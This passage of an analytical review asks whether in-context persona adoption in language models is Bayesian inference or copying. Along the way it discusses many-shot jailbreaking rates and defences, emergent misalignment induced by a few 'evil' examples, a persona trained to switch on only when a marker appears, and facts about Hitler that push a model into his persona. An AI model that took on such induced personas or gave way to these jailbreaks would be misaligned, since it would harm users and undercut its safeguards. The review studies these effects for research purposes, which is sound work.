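That makes 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted λ was positive, which the study interprets as a prior against complicated structures and as evidence against pure copying. With only two graphs, λ is the difference between two starting values divided by 32, so any other difference between a grid and a ring, such as the number of neighbours each word has, would also show up as a preference for simplicity. One of the two fits also reached the limit set for b₀, so its estimates are unreliable.

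The study's interventions are more persuasive, but they do not exclude copying either. The study took the activations at the last word of a grid prompt and put them into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99 per cent of the preference for grid neighbours. Activations that late in the network largely determine the output, so a nearly complete transfer is expected. The transfer also raised the probability of neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt, but a copying circuit could have picked up those pairs from the grid prompt, whose 1,400 words almost certainly included them.

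Steering with a single grid-minus-ring vector recovered 45 per cent of the preference, while random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels recovered almost none. This points to a general signal for which graph is in use, but the same vector worked much less well on specific pairs that the prompt had not shown. *Belief or Circuitry?* concludes that copying and structure inference operate side by side, which fits the results of both Arditi and Ransome better than either explanation alone. It also credits Bigelow and colleagues with evidence for such a dual mechanism, but their paper contains no experiment on induction circuits.

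Literal copying cannot explain the persona results. Each questionnaire item is new, so there is no earlier occurrence to copy, and repeating recent answers would match the persona only half the time. A copying circuit would have to find earlier statements with a similar meaning and carry over the attitude behind the answer, which is much closer to inferring a trait. However, the belief formula also describes accuracy on the graph task, which the model solves largely by recalling pairs of words, so a good curve fit does not by itself show that the model is updating beliefs. The constant shift under steering is better evidence for a prior than the shape of the learning curve.

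## Persona adoption that the number of examples does not predict

A curve that depends only on n, the number of examples, predicts the same behaviour from any two prompts with the same number of examples. In several experiments, persona adoption depended much more on which examples the prompt contained, or on what else was in it, than on how many there were. A Bayesian model with more than two hypotheses can explain some of these results, but its explanations are often hard to test.

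### Facts that identify some people and not others

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and answers about a person's life, written in the first person but without the person's name. The 15 characters were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Another model judged whether Llama answered questions about details such as its name and birthplace as the character would. It also rated, from 0 to 100, how well longer answers expressed the character's worldview. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the published averages.

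| Facts in the prompt | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity adopted | 0.3% | 10.4% | 25.1% | 37.3% | 46.9% | 50.4% |
| Log-odds of adoption | −5.8 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Worldview score | 3 | 5 | 13 | 26 | 28 | 30 |

A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) describing the character produced 100 per cent adoption and a worldview score of 59. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character produced 98.4 per cent adoption and a worldview score of 87.

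The apparent ceiling of 50 per cent comes from averaging over very different characters. The more famous ones reached 80 to 100 per cent, while the more obscure ones stayed at zero. The average also gives a misleading picture of how evidence accumulates. Its log-odds rise by 0.97 between 10 and 20 facts but by only 0.14 between 20 and 32. This slowdown could occur because later facts provide much less evidence, or because the model had already adopted the famous personas and never adopted the others.

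*Belief or Circuitry?* uses a version of the belief formula that lets the curve level off at any fitted value, not only at 100 per cent. This version could match the average, but it would not explain why the curve levels off so high for some characters and at zero for others.

A low prior for obscure people is only a partial explanation, because it delays adoption without preventing it. The likelihood may matter more. A fact is evidence for a particular person only if the model has learned that it is true of that person. If the model has learned nothing about a minor chronicler's childhood, it assigns facts about that childhood roughly the same probability for him as for his contemporaries, and 32 such facts may hardly change the posterior. The generic types are an extreme case, because there is no individual for the facts to identify.

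The system prompt's success fits this explanation, because it shows the model can play all 15 characters when told who they are. However, the prompt also described each character's era, style and knowledge, so it may have supplied a character the model did not already have. A better test would first measure how much the model knows about each person, then use that to predict how many facts the model needs to adopt each persona.

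### What the model treats as true

Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether adopting a character changes what the model represents as true. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They then compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "an ether carries light" for Darwin, with false statements the character would have rejected.

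With 32 facts in the prompt, the probe's truth scores fell by 0.50 for false statements the character believes and by 1.38 for false statements the character rejects, a gap of 0.88. Scores for plainly true statements fell too. The gap therefore reflects a smaller drop for the character's false beliefs, and the probe did not start to score them as true.

This gap did not track adoption. It was already 0.88 with ten facts, although adoption doubled between ten and 32 facts. The gap was largest for a generic 1930s radio engineer and smallest for the Victorian spiritualist and Richard Nixon, even though Nixon is well known. Facts about the wrong characters still produced a gap of 0.67, so most of it seems to come from historical biography in general. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

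These results are consistent with persona inference, since a Bayesian who concludes that Darwin is speaking should predict what Darwin would say about the ether without believing it. They are evidence against the stronger claim that the model comes to share the persona's beliefs. Even the fine-tuned models defended the character's false claims only 14 per cent of the time when challenged, and often retracted them while staying in character.

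The model may instead have inferred that the user wants it to play a part. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, describes persona adoption from examples as largely role-play. "Darwin is speaking" and "an assistant is playing Darwin" predict the same answers to most questions, so an adoption curve cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when someone challenges the character's claims, so the retractions help to tell them apart.

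### When examples change unrelated answers

Berczi and colleagues gave models individually harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his taste in music. In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers that adopted his identity passed 50 per cent at about six facts and reached nearly 100 per cent by 15. The sigmoid from Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve well. In GPT-4.1, adoption levelled off at about 90 per cent.

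The change spread to questions that had nothing to do with the facts. On a 100-point scale of how well answers fit human values, Llama's average fell from about 92 to 53 on five main questions and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the post elsewhere gives 20 to 30 for Llama with 32 facts. None of the facts expressed an ethical view that the model could copy, so inference to a whole character explains the spread much more naturally than copying does.

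Prompts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced almost no change of persona, even with 90 examples. But *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports that fine-tuning on narrow data can have much broader effects. Sturgeon and colleagues mention a model that began to answer like someone from the 1800s after training on archaic bird names.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that lists of birds and dishes do not correspond to a coherent persona in the model. This can't fully explain the result for birds if fine-tuning on them does bring out a persona. A Bayesian could say that an ordinary assistant answering questions about birds would also produce a list of bird names. The ordinary assistant has a far higher prior than the persona, and more examples of the same kind do little to rule it out.

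The same competition between broad and narrow explanations could affect persona transfer. Anil and colleagues found that misbehaviour carried over to a new topic only when the examples were varied. Suppose, for illustration, that a persona that misbehaves on one topic has a prior of 1 per cent and one that misbehaves on every topic has a prior of 0.1 per cent. If all the shots are about that one topic, they fit both personas equally well, so the narrow persona stays ten times as probable as the general one. The general persona's probability then can't exceed about 9 per cent, however many shots the prompt contains. Varied shots make the narrow persona less probable, so the general one can take over.

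A model that relied on similarity might show the same pattern, because a varied set of examples is more likely to include one similar to the new question. Persona questionnaires would be a cleaner test. An experimenter could show the model only a narcissist's answers about work, then ask about family, and check whether adding more examples about work stops helping.

Other studies find broader effects. Afonin and colleagues (2026) report that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned, which agrees with the large effect that Liu and colleagues found on one Gemini model. A Bayesian can explain these results by giving the general persona a higher prior than the narrow one. But without an independent estimate of the two priors, the theory can explain both transfer and its absence.

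In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave four models eight examples of openly evil answers to general questions. The models' answers to 2,000 unrelated prompts then averaged 17 out of 100 for evilness. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored 28, and models instructed to be evil in a system prompt scored 50.

In the fine-tuned models, evilness faded as prompts became less similar to the training data (average correlation −0.75). With the eight examples, it did not fade (correlation +0.43). The paper concludes that examples in a prompt can produce a general change of persona, whereas fine-tuning on narrow data produces a more local change. However, the paper seems to measure distance from the insecure code, not from the eight examples. If so, there was little reason to expect evilness to fade with distance in the models given only the examples. The experiment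 also tested only one number of examples, so it gives no curve to compare with a power law.

### A warning that outweighs 205 shots

With 205 shots in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 61 per cent of the time. Adding a short warning cut this to 2 per cent, while adding 20 examples of refusals cut it only to 54 per cent. In log-odds, the warning subtracted 4.3 and the refusals 0.29. (Anil and colleagues' main text says that the questions were about deception, but their appendix says that they covered every category of harm. The appendix is probably right, because their other results at 205 shots average 59 per cent over all categories and 73 per cent on deception.)

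The refusals had roughly the effect that counting evidence would predict. Averaged over the categories, the rate of harmful answers rose from 46 per cent at 128 shots to 59 per cent at 205, an increase of about 0.007 in log-odds per shot. Each refusal lowered the log-odds by about 0.014, so it offset about two shots in this range. The warning had a far larger effect, reducing the rate at 205 shots to about the level that 16 shots produced without it. These comparisons are calculated from the published rates.

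Whether the warning counts as a prior or as evidence makes little difference. If it only makes a careful assistant more probable, Bayes' rule subtracts the same amount from the log-odds whether the warning comes before or after the shots. This reduction should then be the same at every n, and enough further shots should cancel it.

The warning could also make each shot count for less. If someone may be trying to trick the assistant, that person could have written the run of bad answers, which would then reveal little about what the assistant will do next. If this were the warning's only effect, each shot would have to keep about 31 per cent of its usual weight to produce the measured 2 per cent.

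The published results can't show whether the warning subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds or discounts every shot. At 64 shots, a fixed subtraction predicts harmful answers 0.5 per cent of the time and a discount on every shot predicts 1.3 per cent, or about one and three harmful answers respectively on the 256 test questions. Anil and colleagues report that the warning kept the rate low at every length they tested, which is consistent with both. As with steering, a persona questionnaire could distinguish the two by measuring whether the warning's effect on the log-odds stays constant or grows with n.

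Other experiments suggest that an example's effect depends on context. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the Hitler persona, then gave it examples of an ordinary AI assistant. Early in training, the first four to eight examples made the Hitler persona more likely. They think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data, and the model recognised the format before the content had much effect. A Bayesian can count format as evidence too, but a curve based only on the content of the examples would not predict this reversal.

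They also trained a model to adopt the persona only when the prompt contained a particular marker. Ordinary assistant examples lowered adoption from 60 per cent to zero when they carried the marker, but raised it to 72 per cent when they did not. This makes sense if the model holds separate beliefs about marked and unmarked text, so that an example in one format is not evidence about the other. This explanation is reasonable, but it adds a hypothesis for every format the model might treat separately.

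In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how examples interact with defensive prompts. One prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, and another gave it the task of answering safely. They argue that three examples of refusals should strengthen the model's belief that it is a safe assistant under the role prompt. Under the task prompt, they expect the examples to draw attention away from the instruction.

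On their main dataset, they report that the refusals raised the rate of safe answers by an average of 2.2 percentage points under the identity prompt and lowered it by 8.7 points under the task prompt. But the identity-prompt average leaves out a reasoning model that the task-prompt average includes. With that model included, so that both averages cover the same five models, the refusals lowered the rate by 0.9 points under the identity prompt. Across four datasets, the average changes were −0.9 points for the identity prompt and −4.0 for the task prompt, both with a standard deviation of 5.4.

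The gain that the Bayesian argument predicts therefore disappears. The loss under the task prompt is even harder to explain as an update about personas, because a refusal should favour a safe assistant under either prompt. Under the task prompt, even three ordinary, harmless questions and answers lowered one model's rate of safe answers from 96.5 to 75.3 per cent, a drop of 2.2 in log-odds. Diluted attention is a plausible cause, but it is a limit on how the model processes text rather than an inference from the examples.

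### Evidence within a single answer

A shot is also a poor unit of evidence because its tokens are not equally informative. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct one question in three roles, as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then measured the surprisal of each answer under the same model with two system prompts, one naming the role and one describing a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, surprisal was two to three times as high with the assistant prompt as with the role prompt. By token 80 the difference was much smaller.

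These figures are running averages from the start of the answer, so the model may adapt faster than they show. If all the extra surprise fell in the first ten tokens, the average would still be declining at token 80. G. suggests that the model is moving from its assistant prior towards the role, but calls this reading speculative. The model could also be picking up the pirate's vocabulary without inferring anything about a pirate. With only three roles and one question, the experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

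A one-word answer and a paragraph should not count as equal evidence. In a persona questionnaire, the model sees one informative answer token per shot. In a long answer, the opening may reveal most of what the model can learn about the speaker. The single κ that Arora and colleagues fit can't describe what happens within a shot.

Such fast adaptation is hard to reconcile with the slow rise in harmful answers. With eight full answers as examples, Claude 2.0's average rate of harmful answers was only about 0.6 per cent. If 20 tokens are enough to recognise a speaker, eight answers should be more than enough. However, playing a pirate is harmless, so the model may resist it much less.

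Alternatively, the model may expect the speaker to change between answers. It would then have to learn both who is speaking and how persistent a character is. If it starts with a Beta prior over the rate of change, the probability it assigns to a change falls as 1/n after n answers without one, like the probability of a mismatch in the earlier Beta model. A language model could then recognise each speaker almost immediately and still show a power law across shots. This explanation would not account for exponents above 1, and nobody seems to have tested it.

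### The end of a long prompt

The probability of a matching answer declines near the end of long prompts, which led Arora and colleagues to leave out the last 10 per cent of shots. A Bayesian choosing between fixed personas would not show this decline, because another matching shot can't make a matching answer less probable. Forgetting doesn't explain the decline either, because it would produce a plateau.

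The most likely cause is that models use very long prompts less reliably, perhaps because they saw few texts of that length in training. The problem is not universal, since Anil and colleagues tested prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no levelling off in the rate of harmful answers. Leaving out the final shots is reasonable for studying how a model updates while it can still use its prompt. But a law fitted to the first 90 per cent of shots predicts that adoption will keep rising or stay level to the end, where many of these models began to do worse.

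## Direct tests of whether a model's predictions obey Bayes' rule

Some Bayesian learner can match almost any curve of persona adoption, given enough freedom to choose its prior. A stricter test checks rules that every Bayesian learner obeys, whatever its prior. Researchers have run such tests using coin flips, random numbers, arithmetic and other people's preferences. None of the studies below tested a model's own persona, so they provide only indirect evidence about persona shifts.

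### The martingale property with a coin

Suppose a Bayesian starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior over a coin's bias and sees three heads in four flips. Its forecast of heads is now 4/6, or 66.7 per cent. If it imagines one more flip, the forecast becomes 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails. It expects heads two-thirds of the time, so the average of the two new forecasts is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3.

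The average equals the original forecast, as the martingale property requires, and the same holds for any number of imagined flips. The property still allows individual forecasts to change. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that when a model simulates a population one person at a time, later draws can legitimately differ from earlier ones.

An overconfident learner fails the test. Suppose a learner doubles the log-odds of every forecast, so that it gives heads 80 per cent after the same four flips. Its forecast would be 86.2 per cent after an imagined head and 64.0 per cent after an imagined tail. Weighted by its own 80 per cent forecast, these average 81.8 per cent instead of 80. More imagined flips raise the average further, even though the learner has seen no new evidence.

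A forgetful learner passes, though. Suppose it multiplies its stored counts of heads and tails, a and b, by γ before adding each new flip. With a forecast of p = a/(a + b), its average forecast after one imagined flip is

(γa + p) / (γ(a + b) + 1) = p.

By this calculation, made for this text, the martingale test cannot detect steady forgetting. The reordering test suggested earlier would reveal it.

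### Drift in imagined data

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, let it generate many continuations, and compared these with continuations from a Bayesian reference model. One statistic measured whether the average value drifted along the continuation. Another measured whether a generated value was as closely related to a much later value as to the next one, as it should be if order carries no information.

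| Data | Observed | Imagined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | mostly within the Bayesian range, except for GPT-4 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | more frequent departures |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | clear departures in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diseases | 80 | 40 | departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian reference on other sets of numbers. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain the coin results, because replacing the reference's Beta(1, 1) prior with Beta(1, 11), which makes tails much more likely, changed the permitted range by only about 0.0001.

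The failures on long continuations are harder to interpret. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step accumulates. If that chance is 1 per cent, 22 per cent of continuations go wrong within 25 steps and 63 per cent within 100. A model could therefore update correctly on real data and still fail because the data it generates are poor. Falck and colleagues removed outliers to limit this problem, but the departures on short runs of numbers and symptoms are more persuasive.

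Their last test measured uncertainty by estimating the coin's bias from each continuation and checking how widely the estimates varied. For a Bayesian, this spread should shrink roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of observed flips should halve it. It shrank more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Forgetting would slow the shrinkage, so this test can detect a fault that the martingale test misses.

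Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do rule out exact Bayesian updating in these models, but whether updating is approximately Bayesian depends on the size of the departures. The departures may also be correctable. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that two interventions reduced martingale violations in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on multiple-choice questions, and preserved or improved the models' calibration.

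### Averages over different orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples changes a model's forecasts and ask how much accuracy this costs. Suppose a Bayesian would forecast heads at 50 per cent, while a model forecasts 60 per cent with the flips in one order and 40 per cent in another. The average forecast is exactly right, but each single forecast costs about 0.03 bits. (A bit is the unit of NLL when the logarithm has base 2.)

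The paper proves that the expected loss from using one random order equals the loss of the averaged forecast plus a penalty that is never negative. This is true of any predictor, Bayesian or not, so only measurements can support the claim in the paper's title.

After 256 coin flips in a single order, Qwen 2.5 7B's predictions were each 0.020 bits worse than a Bayesian's on average, and the 14B version's were 0.011 bits worse. When forecasts were averaged over different orders of the flips, the differences were 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits. The two pairs of figures measure the difference from the Bayesian forecast in opposite directions, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much averaging helps.

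After 256 flips, a Bayesian loses only about 0.0028 bits from not knowing the coin's exact bias, by the d/(2n) formula. Adding the model's extra 0.020 bits gives roughly the loss of a Bayesian that has seen only 32 flips. This comparison is this report's own calculation, and part of the extra loss may come from the scoring method, which mixed 1 per cent of uniform guessing into the model's forecasts. When it sees the flips in a single order, the model predicts well but seems to use its evidence inefficiently.

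Chlon and colleagues also compared the averaged forecasts with non-Bayesian rules. After four flips, the 7B model was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency of heads. Raw frequency is a weak comparison because it gives zero probability to any side that has not come up yet. Adding one to each count fixes this, but it cut the Bayesian advantage to 0.017 bits, and the advantage disappeared by 64 flips. Chlon and colleagues note that the add-one rule is itself Bayesian with a uniform prior. The comparison therefore rules out raw frequency, but not other alternatives such as a learner that forgets earlier flips.

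Another experiment made the model's forecasts more coherent but slightly less accurate. Resetting the position numbers inside the model removed information about which example came first. Its forecasts then varied about 21 times less when the examples were reordered, but its NLL rose from 0.616 to 0.636.

The clearest evidence about mechanism came from copying activations between prompts. Chlon and colleagues found a part of the model's activations that encoded the numbers of heads and flips. Copying this part from one prompt into another restored 88 per cent of the difference between the model's forecasts for the two prompts, while copying random directions restored none. The model therefore uses these counts, although a program that only tracks frequencies would also have to use them.

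Persona curves, which researchers usually average over many random prompts, could hide a similar dependence on order.

### Biased coins and short memories

Gupta and colleagues found that their models initially favoured heads but gradually shifted towards the coin's true bias. They interpret this as roughly Bayesian updating from a poor prior. Convergence alone is weak evidence of Bayesian updating, since a model that simply counted heads would also converge. Larger models in the Pythia family did not use the flips better than smaller ones, and the largest often did worse.

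They describe the discount on older evidence as slight, but their fits to a coin whose bias changed halfway imply very short memories in some models. The memory columns, calculated from their fitted values, give the largest number of equally weighted flips that the discounted evidence can equal.

| Model | Discount γ, base | Memory, base | Discount γ, instruct | Memory, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
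| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 flips | 0.31 | 1.4 flips |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 flips | 0.47 | 1.9 flips |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 flips | 0.91 | 11.2 flips |

Gupta and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster, but the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B forgets more slowly. The γ of 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct cannot carry over to persona prompts. At that value, the last five shots would hold about 98 per cent of the total weight, so the curve would be almost flat after about five shots, but the same model's persona curves keep changing for much longer. This supports the earlier suspicion that the models forget because the coin changes.

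A newer test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), kept the bias fixed and found a different fault. It gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, one flip per turn for 100 turns. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 100, like the overconfident learner in the earlier example.

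Other tasks in the same study are closer to inferring a persona. The models had to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to, or whether a patient tended to exaggerate symptoms. Larger models identified these hidden traits better but did not reliably use them to predict ratings or medical urgency. The traits belonged to the user, so the tests did not measure whether a model infers its own character.

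### The weight a model gives its own prior

Under Bayes' rule, the prior log-odds count once, at full strength. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured whether this happens when someone suggests an answer to a model. In one of their examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. They first recorded the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones. They then presented one wrong answer, either as a user's statement or as the output of a tool, and measured the probabilities again. Their formula is

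final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the message.

A rational receiver has a weight w of 1. Suppose the model initially favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1. To change the model's preference, the message must favour 137 by more than 20 to 1 if w = 1, but only by more than 3.3 to 1 if w = 0.4.

On arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. It was lower for tool outputs (0.00 to 0.44) than for users' statements (0.30 to 0.85). Across 51 combinations of model and subject, including word problems, logic and physics, w ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Taken literally, these values mean that every model gave too little weight to its prior.

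A weight below 1 could reflect the model's assumptions about the source's mistakes as well as a failure to use the prior, though the paper does not make this argument. The benchmark of 1 assumes that the source's wrong answers are all equally likely. If the source tends to make plausible mistakes, a plausible wrong answer is weaker evidence. In the extreme case, the model assigns the source's mistakes the same probabilities as its own. The wrong answer's initial probability then cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the measured weight across wrong answers would be zero.

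A result on logic problems is harder to reconcile with coherent belief. Models that had correctly rejected an invalid solution when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when the prompt offered it as an answer. A model's correct judgement in one prompt evidently doesn't always determine its answer in another. Similarly, what a model reports about its persona might not determine its answers to other prompts.

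If a low w also applied to personas, the prior fitted to a curve would be too high. A persona that starts at 0.1 per cent has log-odds of −6.91. With w = 0.4, these would become −2.76 at the first shot, equivalent to a prior of about 6 per cent. One could test this by fitting the curve from the first shot onwards and comparing its value at n = 0 with the measured starting point.

### Descriptions and demonstrations

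Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, asked how many examples a statement about the task can replace. They showed models numbers scattered around an unknown mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and asked for the next number. Some prompts also said where the mean probably lay and how accurate this information was. A description with a standard deviation of 10 is as precise as 36 examples, because (60/10)² = 36. The best prediction is then

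(36 × described mean + n × average of the examples) / (36 + n).

For instance, if the description gives 510 and four examples average 550, the best prediction is 514. By the paper's measure, such a description was worth 34.6 examples to the Bayesian reference. Without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), it was worth less than a third of that to every model. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the reference.

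They then made one description in ten wrong and said so in the prompt. For the reference, this reduced the value of a description from 34.6 examples to 5.0. A predictor that never used the examples to judge whether the description was wrong would get a value of only 0.3 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the reference with reasoning, but reached only about 1 example without reasoning.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, similarly found that models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, whereas modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors when the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods. They compared models' updates with exact posteriors and also looked for sets of probabilities that would let someone bet against the model and win whatever happened. For example, if a model gives 60 and 50 per cent to two outcomes of which exactly one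 must occur, a bettor who treated those probabilities as fair prices would pay 1.10 for bets that return 1.00.

The results without reasoning are more relevant to persona questionnaires, where the probabilities of Yes and No are taken immediately, before the model can reason. Even if a model can calculate a posterior for a stated problem, it may not use one to determine its own character.

Nguyen and colleagues' measure could still be useful for personas. In the two-persona model, if each shot adds 1.1 to the persona's log-odds, a description that adds 3.3 has the same effect as three shots, however many shots the prompt already contains. Measuring how many shots the description is equivalent to at several values of n would test whether it shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, as in the test for steering.

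### Training a model to update

A model can also learn to behave more like a Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights to a user over five rounds. After each round, the model was told which of three flights the user preferred. One version was trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and another on the flights users actually preferred.

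The first version agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent. The original model was near the chance level of 33 per cent. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either trained model's accuracy. Individual recommendations may still have changed, because gains and losses in accuracy can cancel out.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then altered the activations that represented the user's preferences. The choices of the model trained on Bayesian recommendations followed the altered beliefs with a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. The other model scored 52 per cent, although its activations also contained information about the preferences. They conclude that the first model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

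Again, the hidden preferences belonged to a user. The results also show that a good persona curve implies little about updating in general. Bigelow and colleagues fitted smooth persona curves from a version of Gemma 2 9B, but in this study the original model could barely infer a traveller's preferences.

### The missing persona experiment

Persona questionnaires would suit these tests well. An experimenter could start with a prompt that mixes shots from a narcissist and from the default character, so that the model's forecast for a held-out statement is well away from 0 and 100 per cent. The model would then answer other randomly chosen statements by sampling from its own Yes and No probabilities, and each answer would be added to the prompt as another shot. If the model is Bayesian, its forecast for the held-out statement should stay the same on average. Because each answer is a single word,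 the model has far less opportunity to go wrong than in Falck and colleagues' experiments.

Existing fits already predict a violation of Bayes' rule. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on psychopathy, the fitted κ is 0.064. If the persona gives matching answers 99 per cent of the time, the default character gives them 2 per cent of the time, and the persona currently has a probability of 90 per cent, the forecast of a matching answer is 89.3 per cent. With this κ, the forecast would average 90.8 per cent after one answer generated by the model itself, and it would keep rising with more such answers. Measuring this drift would test the low κ without fitting another curve.

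Testing the same mixed shots in many different orders would show whether the model forgets earlier shots. Comparing the spread of individual forecasts with their average would also show whether persona adoption is Bayesian only on average.

Contradictory shots, like those in Yan and colleagues' mixed prompts, would help to show which hypotheses the model is using. The table shows the predicted probability of a matching answer after 24 shots for two hypothetical Bayesian learners. One weighs a persona that matches 90 per cent of the time, with a prior of 1 per cent, against a default character that matches 30 per cent of the time. The other estimates a single unknown matching rate, starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior.

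| Matching shots out of 24 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two personas | 30% | 30% | 88% | 90% |
| One unknown rate | 27% | 50% | 73% | 96% |

Both learners would pass the martingale and ordering tests because they follow Bayes' rule exactly. But the first switches abruptly between two characters, while the second changes almost in proportion to the share of matching shots. If a language model passed these tests and also switched abruptly, that would support the two-persona explanation much more directly than a power law does.
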